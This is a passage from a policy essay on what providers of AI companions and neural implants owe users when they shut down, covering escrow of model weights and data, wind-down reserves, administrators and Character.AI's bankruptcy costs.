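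Some developers resist the idea that leaving participants without support is blameworthy. One, in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, calls it a gray area because researchers tell participants many times that they may not benefit, and participants still consent. But agreeing that a device might not help is different from agreeing to lose it after it has helped. Another developer in the same study had already written continued access into the trial protocol. A better objection is that the cost of an open-ended duty to provide support could stop some trials from starting.

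Sharing the duty among universities, companies and doctors would spread the cost, but each could end up waiting for the others to act, a danger that *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* identifies. Any such arrangement therefore has to name in advance who is responsible for acting.

Van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026) give the most practical advice, in *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*. They think a trial should not begin unless there is enough money for participants to have the implant removed or to refuse removal and keep it. They also want a plan for spare parts and for the knowledge needed to repair hardware and software. EU law already requires insurance or a similar arrangement for harm to trial participants, and they want this coverage to explicitly include the maker's bankruptcy. They also favor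 hardware that later devices could use. An ethics committee can insist on all this because it must approve the trial before anyone has surgery.

For devices already on sale, *Orphan medical devices* (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory "exit-insurance" or another scheme to guarantee continued access. The Argus II is one of its three case studies. If Second Sight had paid 5% of the device's $150,000 US price into a fund for each of 350 patients, the fund would have held about $2.6 million, enough to pay three people $200,000 a year for a little over four years. They could have answered the phone when Ross Doerr needed an MRI scan, though the money would not have been enough to finish the "virtual electrodes."

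### What an AI escrow would have to contain

Business customers have long arranged for an independent custodian to hold source code in escrow and release it if the software company fails. Knox and colleagues suggest that companion providers commit to open-sourcing their code or handing the service to a steward if they close. Code alone would not bring an AI companion back, though. A new operator would need:

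- the weights of every model in the service, including those that filter messages or choose which model answers;
- the code that runs the models, with the exact versions of other software it relies on and details of the chips it needs;
- system instructions, character descriptions, filter settings and routing rules;
- users' accounts, memories and conversations, encrypted and preferably with a separate custodian;
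- encryption keys, the web address, the app-store accounts and, for a robot or implant, the key that signs updates;
- the safety tests and written operating instructions;
- legal permission to use all of it, including contracts that suppliers will honor.

A provider that rents its model from another company could deposit a character's description and memories in escrow, but not the model's weights, unless the model's owner joined the agreement. Many small companion apps may rent their models this way.

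Deposits also go out of date with the next update. The custodian should start the service from the deposit every few months and compare its answers with those of the live product. Otherwise, a missing key may go unnoticed until everyone who had it has left.

Creditors might also object. Character Technologies is seeking to sell or license "all or substantially all" of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. A release from escrow could lower the price. US bankruptcy law also often overrides contract terms that take effect only because a company has filed for bankruptcy. It would be safer to trigger the release when the service stops, and to give the new operator a license instead of ownership so that creditors could still sell the technology to someone else.

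### Who pays for the computing and fixes the faults

A custodian that held all the files would still need money to run the system. Computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) explains. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI took in $5.3 million in August 2026 and that computing made up 45% of its costs. With a monthly loss of $8 million to $9 million, its total costs were about $13 million to $14 million, of which computing would be roughly $6 million. That is only about 50 cents per monthly user, but the people who stayed to the end would probably be the heaviest users, and so would cost more than the average.

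The new operator could charge users, draw on a reserve or find a sponsor, who may want something in return. Knox and colleagues quote Ted Chiang's novella about digital pets whose developers agree to release the source code. About twenty owners remain, and they can't afford to move the pets to a new platform. A company offers to pay if it can turn copies of the pets into sexual partners. Though fictional, the story describes the bargaining position of a small group of attached users well.

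Somebody also has to deal with safety faults. A new operator can often block a bad response quickly with a filter or an instruction, but retraining a model takes the original training code, suitable data and people who understand both. Those people may be hard to find, since Disney hired Character's previous chief executive before Character filed for bankruptcy.

An escrow agreement should name a maintainer, pay it in advance and let it switch the service off. If nobody will take the job, the service should probably stay closed.

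### When the weights themselves are dangerous

Publishing a powerful model's weights is irreversible. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy them, run them without the provider's filters and train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, its users' attachment would be a poor reason to publish the weights.

An escrow custodian can release the weights to a single operator instead of publishing them. The operator would run the model on its own machines, as the old provider did, and users would send it messages without ever receiving the weights. Amazon did something close to this with Claude 3 Haiku.

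The escrow copy is one more copy that thieves could steal. For the most capable models, it could stay encrypted in a data center that already meets the provider's security standards, with two organizations each holding half of the key. If no operator could run such a model safely, it should stay locked away, and users would get their exported memories and help moving to another system. Releasing a small, old companion model adds little general danger when people can already download stronger models, though it could still harm the people who talk to it.

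### What three months would cost

A reserve is the provider's own money, set aside for closing down. With a bond, another company promises to pay a fixed sum if the provider doesn't meet its obligations. Insurance spreads the risk across many providers, and Knox and colleagues suggest using it to keep a companion's infrastructure running. The EU requires companies that sell package holidays to have similar protection, which pays for refunds and, where the package includes transport, for stranded travelers' journeys home.

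Character.AI's finances give a rough idea of the amount needed. At its reported loss of $8 million to $9 million a month, it would lose $24 million to $27 million over three months, or $2.00 to $2.25 for each of its 12 million monthly users. A wind-down of that length could therefore have cost creditors about as much as the $24.7 million in cash that the sale of the app is due to raise.

But the loss depends on costs and revenue, and both would change during a wind-down. People would stop signing up and advertisers might leave. The company could cut marketing, but it would have to pay departing staff and bankruptcy lawyers. The reported loss also includes legal costs that another provider might not have, although Koebler reports that the company called its business unsustainable even without them. The table uses the August figures to show how much the assumptions matter.

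| Assumption for the three months | Money needed | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and revenue stay the same | $24–27 million | $2.00–2.25 |
| Revenue stops and all costs continue | $40–43 million | $3.33–3.58 |
| Revenue stops and only computing continues | $18–19 million | $1.50–1.61 |
| Revenue continues and only computing does | $2–3 million | $0.17–0.28 |

The last two rows are too optimistic because they include no staff to monitor the service. The second row is too pessimistic, since a closing company doesn't need all its staff. A regulator would do better to ask each provider for a wind-down budget than to multiply its losses, because a profitable company has no losses but would still have to spend money to close its service.

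A provider in trouble can't build up a reserve. Setting aside 5% of revenue at its August level, Character would have needed seven to nine years to save $24 million to $27 million. The money has to come from investors earlier, and a trustee has to hold it, or creditors may take it. Insurance also has to be arranged early, because few insurers would cover a company already losing money this fast.

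Character.AI's users are, in a sense, getting almost three months anyway, between the bankruptcy filing and the planned sale. But *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned them that the platform's survival depended on finding a buyer, whereas a reserve would have let the company promise them a date.

### An administrator for a service people can't easily lose

A reserve pays for an orderly shutdown, but sometimes a service has to keep running until a buyer takes over. Britain has a special procedure for this when a large energy supplier fails. When Bulb collapsed in November 2021, a court appointed administrators to keep supplying its more than 1.5 million customers. They ran the company on government money until a competitor took over the customers about a year later.

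Character already has an outsider in charge. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, is also a senior managing director at the company's proposed financial adviser. But his main task in bankruptcy is to get a good price for creditors. An administrator for an essential AI service would also have a legal duty to its users. The administrator could keep the service running, make safety fixes, withdraw anything dangerous, and refuse a buyer that planned to close the service immediately.

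Public money is the hardest part to justify. Households need electricity, and any supplier's will do, but taxpayers might reasonably refuse to pay for someone else's AI companion, especially if the product was harming people. Keeping a service running also means that someone keeps its users' chats. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, quoted by Harrison Dupré, objected that families never imagined their conversations could be auctioned, and some would also object to an administrator having them. The case for keeping a service running is much stronger for an AI system that runs part of a hospital than for a companion, for which a funded three-month closure is probably enough.

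### Who decides that a system is essential

A provider shouldn't decide alone whether its system gets the label, because it would want the label when asking for public money but not when the label brought duties. Users know most about what they would lose, but the loudest campaigners may not represent other users, and people with the most to lose may never campaign.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial regulation that has applied since January 2025, offers a model. Supervisors designate certain technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector after considering what would happen if a supplier failed, which institutions rely on it and how hard it would be to replace. Banks also need exit plans for technology that supports critical functions. Wu notes that large organizations can protect themselves with contracts and technical resources, while individuals usually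 can't, so a regulator for consumer AI would have to do more of this planning itself.

The regulator could ask similar questions, let users petition for a review and let providers appeal. The number of users should be only one factor, or the regulator would overlook products with few users, like the Argus II. Hours of use are informative but ambiguous, since two hours a day on Character.AI could reflect deep dependence, enjoyment or both.

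The decision also has to come before the provider fails, while there is still time to fund a reserve and test an escrow. The label must not become an endorsement, because people could depend heavily on a companion that was bad for them. The regulator would then be planning how to get them safely off it.

### Whether these duties would keep new companies out

It makes sense for a provider's duties to grow as users become more dependent on its product. A new companion app could start with an export button and a published closing plan, which Knox and colleagues want every provider to have at launch. A reserve could follow as people came to rely on the app, and an escrow with regular rehearsals only if sudden closure would do serious harm. A provider might respond by making its product less addictive, which would be welcome. It might also stop measuring dependence, so the regulator would need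 its own evidence of it.

If a large duty began at a million users, companies would have a reason to stop at 999,000 or close the feature, as ByteDance and Alibaba did when China's rules made companions more expensive to offer. A reserve that rises with each user avoids this problem. At Character.AI's rate, an app with 1,000 users would set aside a little over $2,000. But young companies often lose far more than that per user, and escrow costs are not much lower for small companies.

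A large company like Google could easily pay for a wind-down, and might welcome a rule that its smaller competitors could barely afford. Experience with medical devices gives some reason for concern. Akodad and colleagues report that small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the EU's device industry, and that many lack the resources to comply with stricter rules. Low-volume devices seem particularly likely to disappear when makers have to recertify them, so a rule meant to protect patients can leave some with rare diseases without a device.

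A shared fund would help small providers. Each provider would pay according to its number of users and its risk, though careful companies would partly subsidize reckless ones. Some companies would still decide not to launch, which is a loss if their products would have been good, but when a company can't afford to close its service decently, its users bear the consequences. Character raised $150 million in 2023. A reserve of $24 million to $27 million would have been 16% to 18% of that, and investors would have complained but probably still invested.
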